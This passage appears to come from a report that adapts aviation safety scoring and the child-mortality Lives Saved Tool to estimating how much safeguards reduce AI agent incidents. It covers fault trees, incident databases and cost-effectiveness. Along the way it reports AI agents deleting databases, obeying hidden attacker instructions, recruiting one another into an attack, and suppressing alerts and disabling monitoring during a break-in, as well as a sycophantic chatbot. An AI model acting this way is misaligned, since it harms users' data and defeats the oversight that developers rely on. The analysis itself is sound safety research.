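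The amount of flying is public too. GAO reported that US commercial aircraft flew nearly 18 million hours in 1999, so anyone can turn a count of accidents into a rate. Waymo likewise publishes its mileage, but nobody outside the companies knows how many times coding agents have the chance to delete a database in a given month.

Aircraft change slowly, so old scores stay relevant. In the late 1990s, Bozin noted that a large portion of the aircraft that would be flying in 2007 already existed and that manufacturers had designed most of the rest. By contrast, OpenAI stopped running the research model behind most of the break-in within two weeks. A score for how well a warning works on one model may not apply to its successor, so AI experts would need to rescore their measures for each new generation of models.

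One advantage of rapid change is that an AI company can add a working safeguard to all its own products almost immediately. Airlines need decades to replace a fleet, but OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update from every ChatGPT user in about a day.

Finally, responsibility for safety is clearly divided in aviation. Manufacturers answer for design, airlines for training and maintenance, and the government for rules and air traffic control, so the team could assign every recommendation to a named organisation with a deadline. An airline's FAA inspector may also watch it more closely if it has not assessed a risk that the team identified. By contrast, when a coding agent deletes a database, the model's developer, the company that built the agent and the customer who gave it access could each have prevented the loss, but each can reasonably say that the safeguard was someone else's job.

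## Child deaths: multiplying causes by the effect of each treatment

Airline experts had to judge how well each measure would work, because fatal crashes are too rare for trials. Child deaths in poor countries are common enough that researchers have run trials of many treatments. A computer program called the Lives Saved Tool combines the results with data on why children die and how many receive each treatment. It is the fullest working example of intervention modelling in any field.

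### The 2003 estimate

The program grew out of a paper in The Lancet by Jones, Steketee and colleagues (2003). They started with the 9.7 million children under five who died in 2000 in the 42 countries that accounted for 90% of such deaths. They chose 23 measures that poor countries could realistically provide to almost everyone, including breastfeeding, measles vaccine, antibiotics for pneumonia and insecticide-treated bed nets. They then estimated how many deaths each would prevent if its coverage rose to 99%, or 90% for exclusive breastfeeding.

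The estimate was that the measures could prevent 63% of child deaths, or about 6 million a year. That figure includes measures with "limited" evidence, meaning, for example, that the studies were few or conflicting, or had measured illness but not deaths. With only the measures that had "sufficient" evidence, the figure was 57%. The gap was much wider for some causes, such as birth asphyxia, in which a newborn gets too little oxygen. There the figures were 39% and zero, because the only measure on the list was resuscitation and its evidence was limited. The zero reflects a lack of good studies and doesn't mean that resuscitation is useless. An estimate for AI incidents could also give two totals, one for well-tested safeguards and one that adds the promising ones.

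Most of the 6 million deaths were preventable because coverage was so low. Treated nets reached 2% of the children who needed them, and oral rehydration therapy, which replaces fluid lost through diarrhoea, reached 20%. Similarly, OpenAI could monitor its models' reasoning before the Hugging Face break-in, but it was not doing so on the tests that went wrong.

The 63% is an estimate of what full coverage could achieve, not a forecast. The United Nations wanted to cut child mortality by two thirds between 1990 and 2015. By 2019 it had fallen by 59%, according to *Global, regional, and national trends in under-5 mortality between 1990 and 2019*.

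Jones and colleagues left out measures whose effect nobody had estimated separately for each cause of death. One was longer gaps between births, which a study in India had linked to 19% lower child mortality. They also left out mothers' education and less crowded housing, because these lie outside the health services. A model of AI incidents built this way would probably omit safety culture and clear authority to stop a test, for the same reasons.

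### One cause and one treatment

The basic calculation for a whole population is:

deaths prevented = deaths from the cause × share the treatment can affect × efficacy × change in coverage

Winfrey, McKinnon and Stover (2011), in *Methods used in the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)*, work through an example with oral rehydration salts, a powder that carers mix with water. The salts have an efficacy of 93% and can affect 95% of diarrhoea deaths. Suppose that a country has 10,000 diarrhoea deaths a year and raises coverage from 25% to 50%:

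10,000 × 0.95 × 0.93 × 0.25 = 2,209

This figure is too low, because the 10,000 deaths occurred while a quarter of children were already receiving the salts. Few of those children died, so nearly all the deaths were among the others, and they are the ones who benefit from the extra coverage. The program corrects for this by dividing by the share of the original risk that remains at the existing coverage, which is 1 − 0.93 × 0.25, or 0.7675:

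2,209 / 0.7675 = 2,878

Diarrhoea deaths therefore fall by 28.8%.

Any count of AI incidents needs the same correction if some systems already had the safeguard. Suppose a monitor prevents 48% of dangerous deletions wherever it runs, and it runs on half of all coding agents. Extending it to the other half would prevent 32% of the deletions that still happen. The extension prevents 0.48 × 0.5, or 24%, of the deletions that would happen with no monitors. The existing monitors have already cut that total to 76%, so the share of remaining deletions prevented is 0.24 / 0.76, or 32%.

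Some measures protect people who don't receive them. If coverage of a measles vaccine that is 85% effective rose from 75% to 97%, it would prevent 52% of the remaining measles deaths through direct protection alone. But the virus stops spreading above 95% coverage, so the program sets the reduction to 100%. Something similar might apply to AI agents that recruit one another, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did. If enough of them refused to join an attack, the rest might never hear of it.

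### Two measures against the same deaths

Jones and colleagues avoided overcounting by applying each measure only to the deaths that the previous ones had left. Adding up the deaths that each measure could prevent alone would have given a total of 9.64 million, nearly all the child deaths in the 42 countries.

Suppose that two measures can each prevent 50% of the same deaths. The first leaves half of them, and the second prevents half of that half, so together they prevent 75%. The formula that combined the bank warning with better pilot training works for any number of measures:

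joint share = 1 − (1 − share of first) × (1 − share of second) × …

In another example from Winfrey and colleagues, rehydration salts prevent 28.8% of diarrhoea deaths and zinc tablets prevent 25%. Together they prevent 46.6% (1 − 0.712 × 0.75), whereas adding the two percentages would give 53.8%.

The total is therefore more reliable than the figures for single measures. If one of the two 50% measures really prevents only 40%, its figure was too high by a quarter, but the joint share falls only from 75% to 70%. Jones and colleagues found that whenever they made one measure less effective, the others prevented more deaths and the total barely changed.

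The order of the measures affects how much credit each one gets, but not the total. Winfrey and colleagues add a rotavirus vaccine that would prevent 30.6% of diarrhoea deaths on its own, which raises the joint share to 62.9%. The program counts prevention before treatment, so the vaccine gets 49% of the credit. Someone deciding whether to add the vaccine where the salts and zinc are already in place needs to consider only the further deaths it would prevent, which are 16% of the original deaths, or 26% of all the deaths prevented.

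The formula works only if the measures are independent, meaning that the second is just as likely to prevent a death whether or not the first would have prevented it. Two independent measures that each prevent 50% of deaths would together prevent 75%, but the total would be only 50% if both saved the same children and 100% if they saved entirely different children.

Independence can fail because the same families tend to receive every treatment. Victora, Barros and colleagues looked for this pattern in 127 household surveys (*How within-country inequalities and co-coverage may affect LiST estimates of lives saved*, 2013). The highest average correlation was 0.32, between antenatal care and having a skilled attendant at the birth (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). All the others were below 0.2.

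Victora and colleagues then simulated the effect on the number of lives saved and found errors of up to about 10% in both directions. The underestimates seem to come from how they set up the simulation. Their figures can be reproduced only if total coverage of antenatal care rises along with the clustering, from 50% to as much as 75%. If total coverage stays fixed, clustering can only reduce the number of lives saved, and the independence formula overestimates it by no more than about 4% in their examples.

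The error is that small partly because the two simulated measures were weak, preventing 20% and 30% of deaths. If two measures were each 90% effective and each reached half the population, the formula would estimate that together they prevent 70% of deaths. But if three quarters of the people who had one also had the other, the true figure would be 60%. AI safeguards may be even more closely linked, since careful companies probably install several and similar monitors can miss the same attack.

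Coverage can also rise among people who need it less. In Madagascar, the share of children with symptoms of pneumonia who were taken for care rose from 37% to 42% between 1997 and 2008, but it fell among the poorest two fifths of families. Using the national average overstated the lives saved by 63%. Across the 20 countries that Victora and colleagues compared, such errors roughly cancelled out.

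### Efficacy from trials, coverage from surveys

The efficacy figures come from systematic reviews, in which researchers collect all the studies of a treatment and give more weight to the better ones. Some of the figures still rest on limited evidence, as Fischer Walker and Walker (2014) explain in *The Lives Saved Tool (LiST) as a model for diarrhea mortality reduction*.

Giving a dehydrated child a placebo would be unethical, so the figure for rehydration salts comes from three studies of whole communities. The salts reduced diarrhoea deaths by 69% where 74% of children received them. The reviewers assumed that the benefit rises in a straight line with coverage, so they divided 69% by 74% to estimate a 93% reduction if every child received the salts. But the last children reached might benefit less than the first, for example because they live too far from a clinic to have complications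 treated. Testing safeguards on AI agents is easier, because researchers can run an agent without a safeguard in a sealed environment and harm nobody, but they have published few such results.

Very few children died in the zinc trials. One large trial recorded 66% fewer diarrhoea deaths, but the confidence interval ran from a 37% increase to a 96% fall. When studies record fewer than 50 deaths, the program's developers also look at a less severe outcome and use the smaller effect. Zinc reduced hospital admissions by 23%, so they used 23% as its efficacy against death.

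Analysts of AI incidents could use near misses in the same way, since serious harm is rare. The rule is cautious only if a measure works at least as well against severe cases as against mild ones. That assumption seems reasonable for zinc, but a confirmation prompt might stop most careless deletions and do little to stop an agent that is trying to get around it.

Coverage figures come from household surveys, which most poor countries carry out every three to five years. Interviewers ask mothers about things like vaccinations, bed nets and the treatment of recent illnesses. The answers about treatment are often inaccurate, because a mother may not know whether the medicine she gave her child was an antibiotic. People's reports of how often they wash their hands are even less accurate.

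Surveys also record whether a child received care, but not how good the care was. *Using the missed opportunity tool*, which applies the program to four countries, acknowledges that this overstates effective coverage. Counting the cars that received Tesla's recall update would overstate the update's effective coverage in the same way.

### Causes of death from interviews with relatives

Most countries in sub-Saharan Africa do not register deaths reliably, and many children die without seeing a doctor. So researchers often have to rely on "verbal autopsy", in which an interviewer visits the family, usually weeks or months after the death, and asks a standard list of questions about the child's symptoms. Doctors or a computer program then choose the most likely cause.

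The method makes many mistakes about individual children. Malaria and pneumonia, for instance, can both cause fever and rapid breathing. But the totals may still be usable. Suppose, with invented figures, that malaria causes 20% of deaths, and that verbal autopsy recognises 70% of those and wrongly attributes 10% of other deaths to malaria:

recorded share = 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 22%

The recorded share is close to the true one, even though more than a third of the deaths recorded as malaria had another cause. If researchers know the two error rates, they can also work backwards:

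true share = (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 20%

They can estimate those error rates by interviewing the families of children who died in hospital, where doctors had made a diagnosis.

Working out the cause of an AI incident from press reports resembles verbal autopsy, because the investigator has a second-hand account and no physical evidence. But it is harder, partly because journalists ask whatever suits the story, not the standard questions that verbal autopsy interviewers put to every family. The press also mostly covers incidents that are dramatic or involve a famous company, whereas interviewers can visit every bereaved family in an area. Users see only what an AI agent displayed, so they know less about what happened than a mother, who has usually watched the illness develop. Some reports repeat the agent's own explanation, such as the Replit agent's "panic". AI investigators also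 lack the short, agreed list of causes that child-health researchers choose from.

AI researchers could still copy the check against hospital diagnoses. Reviewers could take incidents that investigators later examined with full records, such as the Tempe crash and the Hugging Face break-in, and assign causes using only the early press reports. Their error rates, measured against the investigators' findings, would show how far to trust causes assigned to incidents that have only press coverage. The first estimates would be very rough because so few incidents have been fully investigated.

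### Predictions and measured falls in mortality

Several teams have compared the program's predictions with measured changes in child mortality. *Comparison of Lives Saved Tool model child mortality estimates against measured data* (Larsen, Friberg and Eisele, 2011) used four studies of treated nets or curtains. *Comparing estimates of child mortality reduction modelled in LiST* (Ricca, Prosnitz and colleagues, 2011) examined a charity's health project in Mozambique. *Progress in reducing child mortality and stunting in India* (Alderman, Nguyen and Menon, 2019) tested the program on all of India over ten years.

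| Place and measures | Measured fall in child mortality (95% confidence interval) | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|
| The Gambia, nets | 22% (5% to 35%) | 17% |
| Burkina Faso, curtains | 13% (−7% to 28%) | 19% |
| Tanzania, nets | 8% (0% to 15%) | 12% |
| Kenya, nets | 25% (2% to 38%) | 18% |
| Mozambique, package of measures | 37% | 39% |
| India, national programmes, 2006–2016 | 32% | 24% |

All four predictions for nets and curtains fell within the confidence intervals, and Larsen and colleagues concluded that the program performs reasonably well. But the intervals are so wide that a guess of 10% every time would also have fallen within them. The program's efficacy figure for nets also came from community trials much like two of these studies, so the comparison provides little evidence about how nets perform in ordinary use.

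The program's overall prediction for Mozambique was close to the measured result because two errors offset each other. Deaths in the first year of life fell by 48%, but the program predicted a fall of only 34%. Among children aged one to four, measured deaths (total deaths minus those in the first year) fell from 78 to 61 per 1,000 births, while the program predicted a fall to 43, about twice the measured improvement. The measured rates are also uncertain because they come from interviews with 998 women.

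In India, the measured rate fell from 74 deaths per 1,000 births to 50, while the program predicted a fall to 56.4. Alderman and colleagues describe the predictions as close to the actual values. This is true of the final death rate, but the program predicted only 73% of the fall. In the ten states they examined separately, it predicted between 30% and 74% of the fall. Earlier studies in Niger, Tanzania and Malawi also found that mortality fell further than the program predicted.

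The most likely explanation is that families became richer and better educated. In the program, income and education affect deaths only by raising coverage or reducing risk factors such as poor nutrition, but better-off parents can also buy more food and make better use of medical advice. A perfect match between the predicted and actual fall in deaths would therefore not have shown that the program was right about the treatments. If rising incomes prevented some of the deaths, a model that attributed the whole fall to health measures would have overestimated their effect. Estimates of how much the Commercial Aviation Safety Team contributed to safer flying have the same problem.

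Other errors bias the predictions in the opposite direction. Many of the efficacy figures come from small, closely supervised trials, and Alderman and colleagues cite evidence that government-run programmes tend to achieve less than trials run by academics or charities. The Lives Saved Tool also assumes that a birth in a clinic includes several kinds of care that the clinic may not provide. In the tool's *technical notes*, its developers have since published methods for adjusting coverage for quality and for calculating uncertainty.

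Another objection is that treatments may prevent deaths from causes they do not directly target. In one early trial, treated nets reduced child deaths from all causes by more than 50%, although researchers attributed only about 40% of deaths to malaria. The program could not have predicted this, because it limits a measure's effect to the causes linked to it. Children who avoided malaria may have been strong enough to survive other diseases, or malaria may have caused more deaths than anyone had recorded. Fischer Walker and Walker reply that comparisons with measured mortality show little sign that the program systematically underestimates effects for this reason.

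Organisations can also misuse such figures to claim credit. In *Methodological and Policy Limitations of Quantifying the Saving of Lives*, McCoy, Jensen and colleagues (2013) criticise the emphasis on "lives saved" in global health, using the example of the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. By one estimate, programmes the Fund supported had saved 8.7 million lives by mid-2012, but that is the effect of the programmes as a whole, not of the Fund alone.

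## AI incident databases: what they can and cannot supply

Child-health researchers start with a cause for every death in their sample. The closest equivalent for AI is a handful of public databases built mostly from news reports. In June 2024 Simon Mylius, a systems engineer, proposed using language models to extract causes from large numbers of such reports.

*Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) proposes adapting the root cause analysis that engineers in other fields carry out after a failure. A language model would read each incident report and infer possible causes. Combining the results from many past incidents, and perhaps from imagined future ones, would show which causes recur and help people decide which risks to reduce first. Sidhu and colleagues describe the proposal as a way to draw up fault trees. Mylius developed the method during a four-week course project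 and warned that users would have to allow for its shortcomings.

### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree begins with a harmful event and works back to the basic events that could combine to produce it. Suppose that a coding agent can delete a live database only through these three events:

- A: the agent has credentials that allow it to delete live data
- B: the agent misreads its task and issues a delete command
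- C: an attacker's hidden instructions make the agent issue the command

deletion = A and (B or C)

A minimal cut set is a group of events that is just sufficient to cause the harm, so removing any one event stops that group from causing it. The two in this tree are A with B and A with C. Event A is in both, so removing the credentials blocks every route to a deletion, while a filter for hidden instructions blocks only the route through C.

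Probabilities show how much each route matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that A holds in 20% of sessions, B in 1% and C in 0.1%, and that the three are independent:

chance of deletion = 0.20 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) = 0.0022

| Perfect version of the measure | Event removed | Route that remains | Deletions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter for hidden instructions | C | A with B | 9% |
| A model that never misreads its task | B | A with C | 91% |
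| Credentials that cannot delete live data | A | None | 100% |

Coverage can change the ranking. If only half of the agents with dangerous credentials lose them, the last measure prevents 50% of deletions and falls behind the better model. The 100% figure also applies only to the routes in the tree. An agent could still delete the data another way, such as by running a faulty script that has its own credentials.

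For a past incident, the analyst also has to know which of the basic events occurred. If the agent misread its task and an attacker had also planted instructions, either event would have been enough to cause the deletion. Neither a filter nor a more careful model would have prevented it on its own. An analyst who tested each cause separately might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) review fault trees, Bayesian networks and other established methods, and show how to adapt them to advanced AI. They divide risk modelling into mapping the paths from hazards to harms and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. Mylius's tally could help with the mapping if the reports mention the events on those paths. A journalist will usually report that an agent deleted a database, but may not know what permissions the agent had. In the registry of agent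 incidents that Kumar and colleagues published in September 2026, the field for tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records. A language model that counted causes from such reports could easily miss event A, which is the best one to remove.

### Sorting incidents into categories

Mylius went on to build the AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the model first summarises each incident and classifies the risk. In a second pass, it rates the severity of each type of harm, using only a structured list of the harms because commentary in the original articles had caused errors. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The tracker is now part of MIT's AI Risk Repository, according to MIT FutureTech's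 *Simon Mylius*.

The tracker's causal categories record whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The case in which ChatGPT reassured Allan Brooks and the Replit agent's deletion would probably get the same three labels, although no single measure would have prevented both. Pittaras and McGregor (2023) had already proposed a more detailed scheme, which records a system's goal, its technology and the technical causes of its failure. This scheme is closer to what an intervention model needs, but it has no obvious place for causes such as Uber's decision to cut its test crews from two people to one.

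In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University used a method that does include such causes. Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is Nancy Leveson's method of looking for failures of control in a whole system. They coded 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage, and a common hazard behind them was a failure to keep a minimum distance.

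That hazard describes the Tempe crash accurately, but it applies whether the best remedy was the factory brakes, better tracking software or a second crew member. Walsh and Schulker acknowledge that the losses and hazards they found are not specific to AI. They expect AI incidents to differ from others in the unsafe actions and circumstances that led to them, but these take much more work to establish.

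They show a full causal analysis for only one of the incidents, in which a health system used a model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The model's developers had trained it to predict the cost of insurance claims as a substitute for medical need. Some groups use less medical care than they need, so their costs make them look healthier than they are. Black patients admitted to the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

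Walsh and Schulker examine the part each person and system played. The engineers chose a poor measure of need, partly because they knew too little about the medical and social context. The administrators approved a model they could not inspect, and nobody received feedback on how it worked in practice. Doctors assessed patients with middling scores, but trusted the model and showed a similar bias.

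The analysis leads to four recommendations: include medical experts and a diverse panel in the design, predict illness instead of cost, publish results by group, and try the model in a different role, such as advising doctors. Walsh and Schulker do not estimate how much any of these would help, although they note that leaving the decision to doctors works only if the doctors do not share the model's bias. The effect of predicting illness should be fairly easy to estimate. An analyst could retrain the model on the old records to predict chronic conditions, then count how many of the patients the original model wrongly passed over would now qualify.

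### Do approval prompts prevent harm?

Kumar and colleagues built their registry specifically for failures of AI agents. They collected 602 candidate events from 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates and required a source and a supporting quotation for each record. They also recorded how independently the agent was acting, so researchers may be tempted to use the registry to measure the effect of human approval.

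In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action. Where the agent needed a person's approval for important steps, 8% of records involved actual harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. Someone could read this as evidence that approval prompts prevent 85% of harm. A breakdown by how each event became public shows why that would be a mistake:

| How the event became public | Approval required: records with harm | Fully autonomous: records with harm |
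|---|---|---|
| Real attack or attempted attack | 1 of 1 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure with no attacker | 1 of 1 | 13 of 16 |
| Flaw reported by a researcher or vendor | 0 of 13 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 10 | 1 of 6 |

Of the 25 records with approval prompts, 23 are reported flaws or demonstrations, which seldom harm anyone. The other two are real attacks or failures, and both caused harm. Most of the difference between 8% and 54% therefore reflects how the events were discovered, and Kumar and colleagues warn against reading it as an effect of autonomy. Approval prompts may still work well, because the registry, like the AI Incident Database, leaves out most of the harm that safeguards prevent.

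The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. Every case involves an attacker's hidden instructions, but the registry has 92 failures with no attacker, and 87 of those caused harm. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would never test for that kind of failure. This conclusion does not depend on how common such failures are, so a biased collection of incidents can support it. (Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents.)

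### Measures proposed and measures taken

Intervention models also need a list of possible measures, and *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) provides one. It contains 831 measures extracted from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and research organisations, sorted into 23 types under four headings: governance and oversight, technical and security measures, operational processes, and transparency and accountability.

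How often a measure appears in the catalogue is weak evidence of its value. Of the 831 entries, 373 come from two documents, by the US standards agency NIST and the British government, partly because these list their advice in detail. The wording is also inconsistent. Saeri and colleagues found that "red teaming", which broadly means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, could refer to different actions by different people. An efficacy figure for one version might not apply to another.

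Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, but a measure only had to be proposed for that purpose to enter the catalogue. Each entry has an identifier, a name and, where available, a description, but no estimate of how much the measure helps. Seven of the 13 documents explicitly link measures to the risks they address. Those links could form the rows and columns of an intervention model, but someone would still have to estimate how much each measure reduces each risk.

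Expert opinion could supply some of them for now, as it did for airlines. One of the 13 documents, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, is a 2024 survey of experts. Its ratings record what the experts believed before OpenAI's agents had shown they could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disagreement among hospital reviewers is another reason to treat such ratings as provisional.

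*When AI Fails, What's Next?* looks at what people did after incidents, using 9,705 entries from three databases. A language model found at least one response in 6,902 of them. Depending on the database, 37% to 42% of the labels are for responses missing from an earlier version of the MIT taxonomy, such as lawsuits, product restrictions, compensation and denials. The study does not check whether anyone carried out a reported response or whether it reduced harm.

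One entry concerns disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app. The model extracted nine responses, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and tighter enforcement of YouTube's rules. None of them shows whether children saw fewer disturbing videos afterwards. The study uses only one article for each entry, usually the first one linked, so it would miss a case where the company found and fixed the cause three months later. Unlike lawsuits and apologies, engineering changes often stay private.

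The extraction also introduces some errors. A second language model compared 375 extracted statements with the articles and rated 87% of them faithful. Most of the others omitted a qualification or an attribution, so a company's claim that it had fixed a problem could be recorded as fact.

Only Abraham and colleagues attach an effect size to real-world interventions. They estimate that the risk from deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020. The result remains statistically significant after they correct for testing many interventions. Later, broader measures, including the EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration (an international statement on AI safety), appeared to have no effect or to make matters worse.

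These estimates are too weak to use in an intervention model. The AI Incident Database recorded almost no deepfake incidents before 2023, so a few more or fewer could greatly change the 2020 result. Abraham and colleagues estimated the use of deepfake tools from the number of people who had bookmarked eight of them on the software site GitHub. Governments also tend to act when a problem is growing, which can make a useful law look harmful in a before-and-after comparison. Abraham and colleagues themselves write that no outside intervention has been shown to reduce deepfake risk at a structural level. Even a reliable result in standard deviations would not give the share of incidents prevented, which the model needs.

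### The missing denominator

Incident records can show how well a safety measure works only if we also know how many times harm could have happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents with a monitor caused 30 deletions in 90,000 sessions, and agents without one caused 10 in 10,000. The rates are one deletion in 3,000 sessions and one in 1,000, so the monitor may have cut the risk by two thirds, provided that the two groups were doing similar work. AI incident databases record the deletions at best, and never the number of sessions. Judged by deletions alone, the monitor would look useless or harmful.

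Abraham and colleagues tested whether statistical methods could make up for this. California requires companies that test automated cars to report every collision within ten days, and to report their mileage each year. For 85 months from January 2019, Abraham and colleagues used the same rules to assign each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", first from the AI Incident Database and then from the state's collision reports. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. As in the hospital studies, kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

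kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

For comparison, the doctors who reviewed English hospital deaths reached 0.45.

The result was poor mainly because the database contains so few incidents. It had none in 46 of the 85 months, while companies reported at least one collision every month, so those months could not match. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. Grouping the incidents by year might work better. The two sources also differed somewhat in coverage, because the database seems to include some incidents from outside California and some involving Teslas with a human driver in charge.

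Abraham and colleagues argue that an expert can get more from the same reports than a formula can. Reading the individual incidents, they picked out Waymo's first recorded incident in California in February 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an October 2023 crash. These events reflect important changes in how many cars were on the road, but they do not show whether each car had become safer. The researchers also already knew the industry's history, so a fairer test would give the reports to people who know how the technology works but not what happened to each company.

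Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimate a denominator from public data. In their main example, they ask how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when people in the United States sought support. They compared 2024 with 2025. The incident databases gave wildly different answers:

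| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Cases described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | About 10 times |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

The large increase in the second row comes almost entirely from two entries that each cover many cases. One is based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

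Mengesha and colleagues then made their own estimate by combining figures on how many people use chatbots with OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations indicating possible suicidal plans. That gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They used OpenAI's test results for successive models to estimate the quality of the replies. The estimated number of conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

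The rate of bad conversations can be used to estimate how many were prevented. If 60% of the 2025 conversations had gone badly, there would have been 7.2 million bad conversations instead of 4 million, so safer replies may have prevented 3.2 million. Someone who saw only the rise from 2.4 million to 4 million might have concluded that the safeguards had failed.

The improvement in the calculation comes directly from OpenAI's own tests, so it is not independent evidence that ChatGPT became safer. Those tests used deliberately difficult conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues applied the results to every company's chatbots. When they allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, the method gave a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both had grown. In the remaining 32% of cases, it could not classify the trend. A few usage figures from each chatbot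 company would reduce this uncertainty more than thousands of extra news reports would.

### Incidents that reach the news

An intervention model needs no denominator to estimate the share of known incidents that a measure would have prevented. That share is useful for planning only if the known incidents resemble the unknown ones. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor collects events from a news-tracking service and that language models classify them from short summaries. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built on news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms.

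This selection can reverse how a model ranks safety measures. Suppose that AI agents cause 900 billing errors and 100 database deletions in a year, and that journalists report 1% of the errors and half of the deletions. A database built from these reports would contain nine errors and 50 deletions. Deletions would make up 85% of the records but 10% of the incidents, so a measure that prevents only deletions would look far more valuable than it is.

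Nobody knows either reporting rate, so analysts cannot recover the true totals by dividing the reported counts by these rates. When a rate is as low as 1%, a small difference in the assumed rate greatly changes the result. Nine reports imply 900 errors at a rate of 1%, but 450 at 2%. Weighting incidents by severity helps a little, because those that journalists miss are often less serious. It does not help with serious harms that stay private, such as a conversation that makes someone's delusions worse.

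Companies' private records can also be much larger than the public ones. If the figures in California's complaint against OpenAI are right, outsiders could have known about at most a third of the cases in which the company lost control of agents during testing.

Publicity can also make a tentative finding seem firm. In early 2026 a blog post by the AI Incident Database described fraud using deepfakes as "now a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud "on an industrial scale". More coverage of this kind can give the databases more reports to collect even if fraud has not increased.

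The databases' maintainers are mostly open about these problems. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident timeline* warns that the reports behind its charts vary in quality and detail, and that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. Better software cannot recover the missing detail, because a language model can only guess at a cause the journalist never learned.

### What companies must report

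Mandatory reports could contain information that journalists cannot get. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems to national authorities. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the EU's code of practice for these models also called for reports to include the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis". The final code, which companies sign voluntarily, kept both.

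These reports could therefore contain much of what an intervention model needs, but researchers may never see them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports go to different authorities and that the law does not require anyone to combine or publish them. They also think the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, are narrower. Mengesha and colleagues write that both apply to only a handful of leading developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and that neither requires the reports to be made public. California requires developers to report the date of an incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It does not require them to report causes or corrective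 measures, so a developer could comply without revealing which safeguards were running.

Even the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold, according to state officials. It is one of the best-documented AI incidents because OpenAI chose to publish an account and let outside investigators in, neither of which the state's rules required.

A lower reporting threshold would bring in more incidents, but companies would also have to report more about each one. The most valuable additions for intervention modelling would be the agent's permissions, the safeguards that were running and whether any of them raised an alarm. Companies could also report each year how many agent sessions they ran with and without each main safeguard. California already asks companies for the equivalent figure for automated cars, the number of miles driven.

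## From prevented incidents to spending priorities

To decide whether to buy a safety measure, a company needs to know how many incidents the measure would prevent, how much harm those incidents would have done, how many of them the company's other measures would have prevented anyway, and what the measure costs. No AI company appears to have published all of these figures, so the following example is invented.

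Suppose that a company's AI agents caused 100 incidents last year, each costing $1 million. In 40 incidents the agent misread its task (cause A), in 35 it relied on faulty data (cause B), and in 25 it obeyed instructions that an attacker had hidden (cause C). To keep the arithmetic simple, each incident has only one cause. The company expects a similar year ahead and is considering these measures:

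| Measure | Efficacy | Coverage | Incidents prevented | Yearly cost | Cost per prevented incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: a monitor that checks actions against the user's request | 50% of A | 80% | 16 | $4m | $0.25m |
| Y: confirmation prompts | 30% of A, 40% of B | 50% | 13 | $3m | $0.23m |
| Z: a filter for hidden instructions | 90% of C | 20% | 4.5 | $1m | $0.22m |

The monitor's figure, for example, is 40 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16.

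All three are worth buying if the company can afford them, because preventing an incident saves $1 million and costs about a quarter of that. With only $4 million to spend, the company should choose the prompts and the filter, which together prevent 17.5 incidents, over the monitor, which prevents 16. With $5 million, it should choose the monitor and the filter, together preventing 20.5 incidents. The monitor has the highest cost per prevented incident, but buying it uses money that would otherwise be left over. The aviation experts' first ranking could not have guided this kind of choice, because cost was only a small part of each score.

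The yearly cost should include the disruption a measure causes. If the monitor also interrupts 100,000 legitimate tasks a year, and each interruption wastes $20 of staff time, its yearly cost rises to $6 million, or $0.38 million per prevented incident. Expanding a measure can also cost more or less than its average so far. The filter may be cheap because the company has installed it on the easiest fifth of its systems. If the next fifth costs $2 million, those 4.5 incidents cost $0.44 million each to prevent.

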